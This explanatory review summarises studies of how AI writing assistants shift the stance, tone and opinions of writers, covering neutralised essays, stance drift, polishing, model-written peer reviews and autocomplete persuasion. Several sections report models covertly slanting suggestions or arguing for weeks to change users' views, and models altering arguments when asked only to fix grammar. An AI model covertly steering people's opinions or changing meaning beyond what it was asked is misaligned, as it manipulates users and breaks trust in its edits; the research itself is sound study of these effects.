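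OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A forced choice can also magnify a slight preference, as in Khan and colleagues' test with journal names, so the percentages don't measure how strong the preference is or how much it would affect an ordinary answer.

The default of giving balanced answers is most useful to an author early on, when they want to know what each side thinks. It is more of a problem once they have a position, particularly if the model makes their essay more neutral without being asked. Convovo's prompt suggests that a plain instruction to take a side can be enough to stop the model from being neutral, although the studio tested votes, not essays.

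## Essays that end up neutral

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether a model's help makes people's essays less committed to a position. They paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an argumentative essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five, chosen at random, wrote alone. The other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, however they liked.

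People used the model so differently that Abdulhai and colleagues split them into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users were those who said the model had generated less than 40% of their essay and whose chat logs supported this. The researchers sorted people before analysing the results, so they couldn't adjust the cutoff to improve them.

A judge model, GPT-4o, then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among those who wrote alone.

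### Seven or eight essays

The paper's text gives only this relative increase, and the absolute shares appear only in a chart. The group sizes and the reported test result allow a rough estimate of those shares. If the test compared how often essays were neutral, the estimate is about 40% for the control group and 60% to 70% for the heavy users. This large difference amounts to only seven or eight essays among 27 people.

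The estimate is a range partly because the paper gives two p-values for the same difference, 0.017 in one place and "< 0.036" in another. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups. Both values can be correct, but 0.036 isn't a standard threshold, so one of them may come from a different version of the test. Both are below the usual cutoff of 0.05. But the researchers also compared the groups on many other measures, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one falls below the cutoff by chance.

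An earlier conference abstract of the work, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, describes a study of 50 users. It reports that people found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but it does not mention the essays becoming more neutral.

### Heavy use was a choice

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. The 68.9% figure comes from comparing the control group with people who chose to hand over much of the writing, so randomisation doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and might also have written a neutral one alone.

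Random assignment offers a way to check for this, because it should give both groups a similar mix of people. If undecided writers had simply chosen heavy use, the light users would have written fewer neutral essays than the control group. Light users did resemble the control group in how they rated their essays and in the overall meaning of what they wrote, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the only test of stance in the paper compares heavy users with the control group.

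The randomised comparison is between all 55 people with access to a language model and the 45 without. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the difference would shrink to 12 to 14 percentage points, which a study of 100 people can't reliably distinguish from chance. The effect may still exist, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays written with heavy AI use "fail to convey users' actual opinions". The questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits, but not money and happiness. Without a record of what each person thought beforehand, the study can't show that anyone's essay departed from their opinion.

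### Where the neutrality came from

In two of the published transcripts, heavy users end up with neutral essays. In one, the user asked for ideas and the model offered ten, mostly topics to explore rather than positions to defend. The user then asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The user therefore specified the middle position, although the model's list may have encouraged it.

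In the other, the user asked whether the essay's topic was subjective or objective, then asked the model outright whether money leads to happiness. The model gave a "subjective perspective" and an "objective perspective", and the user asked for a paragraph on each, then one that did justice to both. The finished essay ends by calling the pursuit of happiness "a holistic journey". The model supplied the two-sided answer, but the user had brought up the distinction and chose to build the essay around it.

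Both essays also make the fairly definite claim that money improves happiness up to about $75,000 a year and adds little after that. The paper presents them as neutral, but "up to a point" answers the question, and evidence could refute that answer. An essay that says only that people disagree takes no position. Counting both kinds of essay as neutral makes it hard to tell whether heavy users avoided the question or gave a qualified answer.

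Neutral essays can also be hard to tell apart from conditional ones. One control group participant argued that money leads to happiness only when it meets real needs, such as food and medical care. GPT-4o labeled essays like this, and the researchers don't report checking its labels against human ratings.

The result also comes from a single question, which invites a qualified answer. Writers might find it harder to give a qualified answer when asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Developers train models to give balanced answers to political questions, and this habit could carry over to other subjects, but the study did not test what caused the result. In other experiments on stance, models made arguments more extreme.

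### Satisfied with someone else's voice

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice. The difference in voice was far clearer statistically than the one in stance. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone, and reported about as much difficulty organising their thoughts and struggle with the writing. With groups this small, the lack of a detectable difference doesn't prove that the groups were equal.

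In a summary of the project, Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences". It may be less of a paradox than it seems, since someone earning $8 for an essay can be content with a competent one that doesn't sound like them. The result still matters for how developers train models, because if people rate an answer by how satisfied they are, their ratings may contain little sign that it has replaced their voice.

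Heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as the control group's and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. People writing alone drew more on their own experience. An author can still take a side without using "I", but loses the most natural way to say what they think.

Light users avoided most of these changes. One asked the model how money leads to happiness, took arguments from its answer and wrote an essay arguing that it does. Another gave the model a finished draft, received praise and elaboration, and then handed it in unchanged. These people chose for themselves how to use the model, so their results don't prove that light use is safe for everyone.

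### Measuring a shift in meaning

The second study used the 86 student essays from 2021, which argued for or against self-driving cars. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts that the students had revised after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers tested five kinds of instruction, each with and without the expert's comments: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its opening, and expand it.

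The researchers compared the revisions using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of hundreds of numbers that work like coordinates on a map. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together. Each revision can then be drawn as an arrow from the first draft to the second, with its length and direction showing how much the text changed and in what way. To fit the arrows on a page, the researchers kept only the two directions in which the essays varied most.

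Suppose a draft sits at (0.1, 0.2) and its revision at (0.4, 0.6). The text has moved 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, so the length of the arrow is:

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

If a second essay moves the same distance in the opposite direction, the average shift is zero. If it moves the same distance in the same direction, the average shift is still 0.5, which suggests a systematic bias.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards a region of the map with none of the students' essays. This pattern held for all three models and with a second embedding model.

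But an embedding reflects style as well as argument. In their general revisions, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts did. A more formal tone could push every essay in the same direction without changing anyone's conclusion. Deleting "not" from an essay's main claim would reverse the claim but might barely move the essay on the map. The arrows therefore show that the models rewrite heavily and in similar ways, but we would have to read the essays to know whether the arguments changed.

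The students are also an imperfect standard, because some hardly revised. One student's second draft is mostly the first with paragraph breaks and a new ending. A short arrow can mean that the writer carefully preserved the argument, or that they made little use of the expert's advice.

### Why grammar edits changed more than grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. The detailed results suggest that the expert's comments caused much of this. With one of the embedding models, the average shifts for grammar edits were:

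| Model | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

The expert had commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received those comments and a request to revise for grammar had conflicting instructions. In an essay about distracted drivers, GPT-5-mini's grammar edit added several reasons why people oppose self-driving cars, including hacking and lost jobs. The student's own revision also added a passage on this opposition, so the expert had probably asked for one.

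An author can create the same conflict by pasting in a supervisor's comments and asking for a grammar check. Leaving the comments out should help, but the essay would still shift somewhat, since correcting a sentence always changes it a little.

The results for "minimal" edits are harder to use. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the essay's length but not the amount of rewriting. Claude Haiku's word choice departed further from the original drafts with this prompt than with a request for a general revision. The large shifts therefore don't show that models ignore requests for a light edit, because the prompt didn't ask for one.

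### A reversed reason

One of the grammar edits did change an argument. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The reason now favors the cars, so it no longer supports the conclusion. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait only until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

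A student and GPT-5-mini revised another essay in opposite directions. The student's draft began with a friend's car accident, weighed both sides and ended up wary of self-driving cars. After reading the expert's comments, the student took a firmer position and argued that society should not popularise these cars. GPT-5-mini's general revision supports "continued development and careful integration", though its narrator still wouldn't buy a self-driving car.

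Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits moved the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, whereas heavy use in the user study was associated with neutral essays. Their examples include both kinds of change. GPT-5-mini cut a student's list of objections and called further deployment "the responsible course", while Gemini edited an enthusiastic opening to say that the technology also had "a complex dual potential".

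Models may pull a text towards their own usual answer to the question, which would fit the results of both studies. That answer might be "up to a point" for money and happiness, and cautious approval for self-driving cars. Nobody tested this, but if it's true, an author can't predict the direction of the change without knowing the model's usual answer.

It is also unclear how often the conclusions changed. The researchers say they changed frequently, but give examples rather than a count, and used the stance judge only on the essays about money. They did count emotional words, and general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive language but also 24% to 38% more negative language, which doesn't show that the revisions leaned towards the cars.

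Many of the published examples keep the original essay's position. One student called self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and all five of GPT-5-mini's versions still opposed them. However, the grammar edit softened the claim by adding "likely" and limiting it to "the near term". Authors checking an edit should therefore compare the reasons and qualifications as well as the position.

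### Peer reviews written by models

The third study looked at people using models in their professional work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received about 75,000 peer reviews for its 2026 meeting. A detector from the company Pangram classified 21% of them as written by a model, although the conference prohibited such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind, so both sets of reviews covered the same papers.

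According to the abstract of their paper, scores in models' reviews were a full point higher. But the averages in the results section are 4.43 for models' reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3 points, or about 7%. Reviewers could choose only even numbers from 0 to 10, so raising about one review in seven by a single step would produce this difference. The averages don't show whether the models' reviews avoided extreme scores, which would be the closest parallel to a neutral essay.

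The reviews also differed in what they discussed. A judge model picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each. The table lists some of these and the approximate share of reviews that mentioned each one.

| Point raised | Human reviews | Models' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: clarity | 17% | 12% |
| Strength: novelty | 17% | 16% |
| Strength: relevance | 10% | 7% |
| Strength: practical application | 6% | 10% |
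| Strength: reproducibility | 2% | 4% |
| Weakness: lack of clarity | 14% | 6% |
| Weakness: writing and presentation | 12% | 4% |
| Weakness: limited generalisation | 11% | 18% |
| Weakness: poor scalability | 3% | 7% |

Models were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility as a strength, the paper's most striking figure, but this is a rise from about 2% of reviews to 4%. The differences in complaints about writing and generalisation affect many more papers. The two kinds of review were nearly the same on novelty, which matters a great deal at a research conference.

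Models may criticize unclear writing less because it is easier for them to process. A person who has to read a paragraph three times will probably mention it, whereas a model can summarize it fluently straight away. The study didn't test this explanation.

As with the essays, people chose whether to use a model. Reviewers who used one may have had less time or experience, or may have been more generous anyway. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers, but not between reviewers. The detector can also make mistakes, and if it tends to flag human reviews written in a certain style, those mistakes could explain some of the measured differences.

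The scores are especially hard to attribute to models because the detector analyses only the text of a review. A reviewer could have decided on a score and then asked a model to write the justification. The differences in content are better evidence of the model's influence, because the words probably came from it. If a model's review doesn't mention a paper's writing, that is therefore only weak evidence that human readers will find the paper clear.

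## Rewritten messages that become more extreme or flatter

Heavy users in the essay experiment tended to end up with neutral essays, but other experiments have found that models make a message more extreme. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a position when a model writes an argument for it and a model reads the result. This is roughly the situation when one person has a model draft an email and the recipient has a model summarise it.

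### Following one message

The researchers took 112 propositions from a collection of debate speeches, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. They gave a model a proposition and a stance, and it wrote an argument of at most 100 words without naming the stance. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the proposition and the argument, then chose the stance that the argument seemed to take. Each of nine models did this 100 times for every combination of proposition and stance, and so wrote about 56,000 arguments.

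One message started with the stance "agree" on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". GPT-5.4 wrote that AI "should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully", and listed its benefits in medicine and business. The second copy of GPT-5.4 labelled the argument "disagree strongly". Someone mildly in favour of abandoning AI would have come across as firmly opposed to abandoning it.

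The main measure, the stance preservation rate, is the share of messages that end with exactly the stance they started with. Random guessing would score 20%. The researchers divide the failures into five kinds, one of which is flipping, as in the AI message.

| Measure | Starting stance | Stance after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | Agree or disagree | The strong version of the same side |
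| Moderation | Agree strongly or disagree strongly | The mild version of the same side |
| Moderation to neutral | Any stance that takes a side | Neutral |
| Flipping | Any stance that takes a side | Either stance on the other side |
| Deviation from neutrality | Neutral | Any stance that takes a side |

### Mild positions change most

The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all messages.

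| Model | Preserved | Polarisation | Moderation | Moderation to neutral | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.3 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3 | 32.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 24.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
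| Qwen3-A3B | 54.5 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 51.9 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 17.4 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.8 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 13.7 |

All nine models made messages stronger more often than weaker. The ratio ranged from about two to one for GPT-3.5 Turbo to more than a hundred to one for GPT-5.4. The comparison is fair because two of the five starting stances could become stronger and two could become weaker. Messages rarely became neutral except with Gemma, which turned 32% of "agree" messages neutral.

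Mild stances were the hardest to preserve. GPT-5.4 preserved 15% of "agree" messages and 14% of "disagree" messages, compared with 70% of neutral ones and at least 98% of strong ones. Eight of the nine models did worst on one of the two mild stances, while Llama 4 Maverick did worst on "disagree strongly" (52%).

### Did the text change, or only the reading?

A model that labels every one-sided argument "strong" would produce this pattern even if the arguments were suitably mild. To test whether the pattern came from how the arguments were written or how they were labeled, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about abandoning AI, 20 for each starting stance.

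The human majority labelled all 20 arguments that started as "disagree" as "disagree", while GPT-5.4 labelled all 20 "disagree strongly", so the exaggeration came entirely from the model's reading. According to the human majority, all 20 arguments that started as "agree" argued against abandoning AI, so the reversal happened in the writing, before any model read them.

This check covers one model and one proposition, about abandoning AI, and few propositions are as likely to touch on a model's training. It doesn't show how much of the polarisation in the table would remain if people read the arguments. An author whose readers don't use a model may have less to worry about than the table suggests.

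### Remedies for stance drift

Simple changes to the prompts did little to improve GPT-4o-mini's preservation rate, which stayed between 56% and 59% when the researchers added examples, shuffled the options or asked the model to check its answer.

GPT-5.4 improved more. Asking it to check its work as an impartial reviewer raised the rate from 59.3% to 63.7%, and giving it more time to reason as well raised it to 77.5%. Polarisation fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. However, the extra reasoning made neutral messages less likely to stay neutral (61%, down from 72%).

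Liu and colleagues propose testing longer chains, in which messages pass through several models, and using the preservation rate as a reward when training models. Human readers would need to check the results of that training, because a model could learn to write in whatever way another model labels correctly, even if people found the writing odd or misleading.

### Polishing removes hostility

A model can also change the tone of a message without changing its position. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, compare polishing to audio compression, which narrows the gap between the loud and quiet parts of a recording. They had four fairly small open models rewrite messages that people had already rated for toxicity, politeness, distress and other signals. Classifiers trained on human-written messages then estimated the ratings from the originals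 and the polished versions.

The table shows how much of each signal remained after polishing. A score of 100% means the classifier's estimates followed the human ratings as closely as they did before. Scores can slightly exceed 100% by chance.

| Model | Instruction | Toxicity | Politeness | Emotion intensity | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fix only the grammar | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
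| Llama 3.1 8B | Polish, keep the meaning | 42% | 67% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Polish, keep the exact tone | 64% | 74% | 94% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Make it more professional | 28% | 42% | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | Fix only the grammar | 100% | 99% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3 14B | Polish, keep the meaning | 94% | 97% | 98% | 101% |
| Qwen3 14B | Polish, keep the exact tone | 100% | 99% | 99% | 101% |
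| Qwen3 14B | Make it more professional | 60% | 81% | 94% | 91% |

Hostility and rudeness decreased the most, and the most hostile messages changed the most. Llama polished "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and exclamation marks from 71%. Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss, because translating the messages into German and back changed about a fifth of the words but preserved 92% of the toxicity signal.

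Ordinary polishing preserved emotion intensity fairly well. Distress was unusual in that Llama's polishing made messages at every level of distress sound more distressed. The calmest messages rose by 0.61 standard deviations and the most distressed by 0.27, so the range narrowed.

Chen and Chen retrained their classifiers on polished messages to test whether a reader could learn to detect what the polishing had obscured. For Llama's ordinary polishing, this recovered 39% of the lost toxicity signal and 54% of the lost politeness signal, but none of the smaller losses in emotion intensity and distress. Telling a general-purpose model that the text had been polished closed only 6% of the gap for toxicity. These figures describe particular classifiers and one model's edits, and no people read the polished messages, so a human reader might recover more or less.

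Someone who asks a model to polish an insult may well want the insult removed. But someone writing a complaint may want to sound angry, and would do better to ask only for grammar corrections. Asking the model to keep the same tone is less reliable. Given that request, Qwen changed just 2% of the words, while Llama changed 37%.

### Arguments that sound more neutral

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve student essays and very short arguments. For one model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they compared the texts' sentiment before and after on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from about 0.13 to 0.11, a small move towards neutral.

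Some texts changed more than the average, in both directions. Relative to each text's original score, sentiment fell by more than 20% in about 46% of the texts and rose by more than 20% in about 27%. The median change was −15%, but the mean was +629%, from which Huber and Niklaus infer that positive shifts were rarer but very strong.

Dividing by the original score exaggerates those positive shifts. A text that goes from 0.01 to 0.11 rises by 1,000% but moves only a twentieth of the full scale. Some texts did become more positive, though the percentages don't show that their tone changed dramatically.

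This does not necessarily conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that positive and negative words both increased in essays from one of the same collections. An essay can gain both kinds of word and still be neutral overall. The two studies also used different models and instructions.

### A firmer side in a flatter tone

None of these sentiment scores measure stance. Suppose an author writes, "I'm sick of these clinics dragging their feet!!! They should probably just offer the drug." A model might change this to "Clinics should offer the drug to patients who need it." The new version is calmer because it drops the complaint and the exclamation marks, but it takes a firmer position because it also drops "probably." Models remove such hedges from factual claims too.

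Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues found this combination in an experiment (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026). In it, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, which the participants could edit. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

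On 100-point scales, people rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry after reading the model's versions of their messages. The writers also seemed friendlier and more hopeful, so the model did not simply flatten the tone. Because people did the rating, a model misreading the messages can't explain the greater extremity.

At least some of the change was distortion, even if the writers didn't notice it. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, and the impressions were less accurate when a model had helped with the writing. The models may also have expressed some opinions that the writers had put badly. Writers preferred the model's paragraph 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

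In a follow-up study, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be chance. Generating several drafts and using a trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's stance reduced the added extremity to 3.4 points. However, writers then preferred the model's version to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Paragraphs that seemed less extreme also seemed less clear and confident, qualities that writers like.

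### Why the essays came out neutral

The three experiments on stance differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Essays about money | Debate arguments | Political paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does money lead to happiness? | 112 debate propositions | 100 UK political proposals |
| What the model knew about the writer's side | Whatever the user told it | One of five assigned stances | A rating, reasons or a paragraph |
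| Models | GPT-4o-mini | Nine, including GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-4o |
| Stance scale | For, against or neutral | Five stances | 0 to 100 |
| Who judged the text | GPT-4o | The model that wrote it | People |
| Standard of comparison | Essays by other people | The assigned stance | The same person's own paragraph |

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments both used GPT-4o-mini. In the debate experiment, the share of its messages that were neutral fell from a fifth to about 15%. The same model that was associated with more neutral essays about money therefore produced slightly fewer neutral arguments when it had a stance to defend.

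The essay experiment found no polarisation because its judge could answer only "for", "against" or "neutral", which gives mild and strong agreement the same label. With those three labels, the debate experiment would have counted 92% of GPT-5.4's messages as preserved instead of 59%. The coarse scale can't explain the neutral essays, so they must have another cause.

The most likely reason is that the essay writers could ask the model an open question and get a two-sided answer, whereas in the other two experiments the model always received a stance, sometimes a neutral one. The topic may also matter, because an answer like "up to a point" suits a question about money and happiness better than one about fuel tax. Length may matter too, since an essay has room for objections that a 100-word argument must leave out.

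The direction of a change can also depend on where the text starts. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed each of ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners through 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash in turn, telling each copy to share the important parts. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and all ended near 4.4, so tentative versions became firmer and overconfident ones became weaker.

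The models made tentative texts more assertive and confident texts less assertive, so testing only one kind would have hidden this pull towards the middle. The debate experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because GPT-5.4 left nearly all the strong stances as they were. However, that experiment had models argue for a position and measured their stance, whereas the other had them pass on the important parts of a text and measured assertiveness.

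An experiment could separate these explanations by recording people's opinions first and then randomly assigning whether and how they use the model. Some would write alone, some would ask the model an open question, some would tell it their position, and some would have it edit a finished draft. Every group would write at the same length about policy proposals and about questions like the one about money. People who didn't know how each text was written would judge which side it took, how strongly and in what tone, and would label "up to a point" separately from "no position".

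If neutral texts appeared mainly after open questions, on both kinds of topic, the lack of a stated stance would be the cause. If they also appeared when people told the model their side, but only on questions like the one about money, the topic would be a better explanation. The design used by Röttger and colleagues already includes recorded opinions, random assignment and human readers, but mainly lacks open questions and less political topics. It would also need about 230 people in each group to reliably detect, for example, a rise in neutral essays from 40% to 53%.

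## Writers whose opinions follow the suggestions

In experiments with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types, writers' opinions moved towards the side that the suggestions favoured. These experiments measured opinions directly, which matters because a model can change an essay without changing its author's mind. Abdulhai and colleagues could not tell whether people who handed in neutral essays had become more neutral themselves, because they had not recorded anyone's opinion beforehand.

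### Twice the odds in the writing, ten points in the survey

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used an editor that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3. For half of these writers, it had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's own argument, so the researchers inserted a second instruction before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the assigned side.

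According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with a slanted assistant were "twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant". The paper's own figure is for sentences rather than paragraphs, and it is almost certainly an odds ratio. People who wrote alone criticised social media in 38% of their sentences. Doubling that share would give 76%, which is incompatible with the paper's average opinion scores, while doubling the odds gives about 55%, which fits them.

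Opinions changed less than the writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary) and the writing by about 0.5. Waldron reports that the team also found an influence when it repeated the experiment on another topic.

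Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task because they worried that stating a view would make people stick to it. The experiment therefore can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

### Testing, executions and fracking

Much of the same team fixed this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions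 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had recorded these participants' opinions weeks earlier.

In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who saw the assistant's slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the suggested view than people who did not see them. That average shift could mean that nearly half the writers moved one step, such as from "not sure" to a mild yes, while the others did not move. In the second experiment, only people with the assistant moved away from their earlier answers.

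About 30% of the writers with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. They chose not to accept suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant tended to accept fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the writers who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's side than average, so comparing them with the control group would understate the shift.

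### Who noticed the slant

Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The first figure may overstate how many people missed the slant, because the question combined two qualities, and someone who noticed it could still agree if the arguments seemed reasonable.

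When Jakesch and colleagues asked a similar question, 10% of people whose opinion matched the assistant's said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose opinion it contradicted. Writers are therefore less likely to notice a model's bias when they share it.

### Warnings that failed, and one that worked

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Science News compares the wording to the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which doesn't mention bias, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been.

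A warning did help in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a model that tried to change their view. Some first read a few sentences saying that models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side. This reduced the change in opinion by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

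People may need different defences against chatbots that argue with them and assistants that help them write. A chatbot that disagrees with its user is plainly making a case, so the user can treat it as an opponent. Co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", Naaman told Waldron, because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. However, the experiments also differed in their topics, models and warnings, and nobody has tested the same warning in both settings.

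Williams-Ceci suggests showing the warning next to each suggestion, when it could matter. Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking a model for anything. That would at least give an author a record to compare with the final draft, though neither experiment tested this practice.

### Why opinions moved

The arguments in the suggestions can't alone account for the whole shift in writers' opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in the first experiment by having a third group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete.

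The comparison doesn't rule out persuasion, though. People can skim a list, whereas autocomplete shows an argument just when the writer is looking for one, fits it to the sentence and shows another at the next pause. The same content may persuade better that way. Jakesch and colleagues also argue against persuasion because it should build up gradually, but the slant in people's writing was there from the first sentence. This is fairly weak evidence, because the suggestions could also start in the first sentence and one might be enough to persuade the writer.

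People may also work out what they think from what they have written, which psychologists call self-perception. Or they may change their opinions to relieve the discomfort of disagreeing with their own words, which is called cognitive dissonance. Either would explain why autocomplete had more effect than a list, since only autocomplete put words into people's essays.

A suggestion can affect an essay even if the writer rejects it, so the writers who accepted none may still fit the explanation that people infer their opinions from what they write. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people watched replays of their own writing sessions with a slanted assistant and described what they had been thinking. Many had stopped looking for ideas and were judging the ones on the screen instead. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but turned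 to fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Two others wrote rebuttals, so their subject still came from the suggestions. By that explanation, however, those two should have moved away from the assistant's side.

Williams-Ceci proposes an alternative to Dolan's explanation. Whether or not the writer accepts the suggestions, they may leave one side's arguments freshest in the writer's memory. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

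Saving effort explains the slant in the essays better than the shift in opinions, because answering "yes" in the survey took no more effort than answering "no". When writing the essays, people paid a fixed sum for a short task had a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. In the 2023 experiment, the assistants shifted the writing of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1, but shifted the writing of people who took four to six minutes by only 0.20. Convenience therefore probably accounts for some of the slant in the essays.

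The suggestions didn't save much effort. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 sessions from that experiment and found that people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved by typing less.

A desire to give the answers the researchers wanted is unlikely to explain the result, because only about 14% of participants in the 2023 experiment guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

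### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments show what a model can do when someone sets it up to favor one side. Raters judged that 86% of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions in the 2023 experiment supported the assigned view. An ordinary model's suggestions would usually be less one-sided and would not always favor the same view. Both studies measured opinions soon after a single session, whereas people use commercial products for months.

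Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested longer use, but of a chatbot rather than a writing assistant. They built their own chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

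| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

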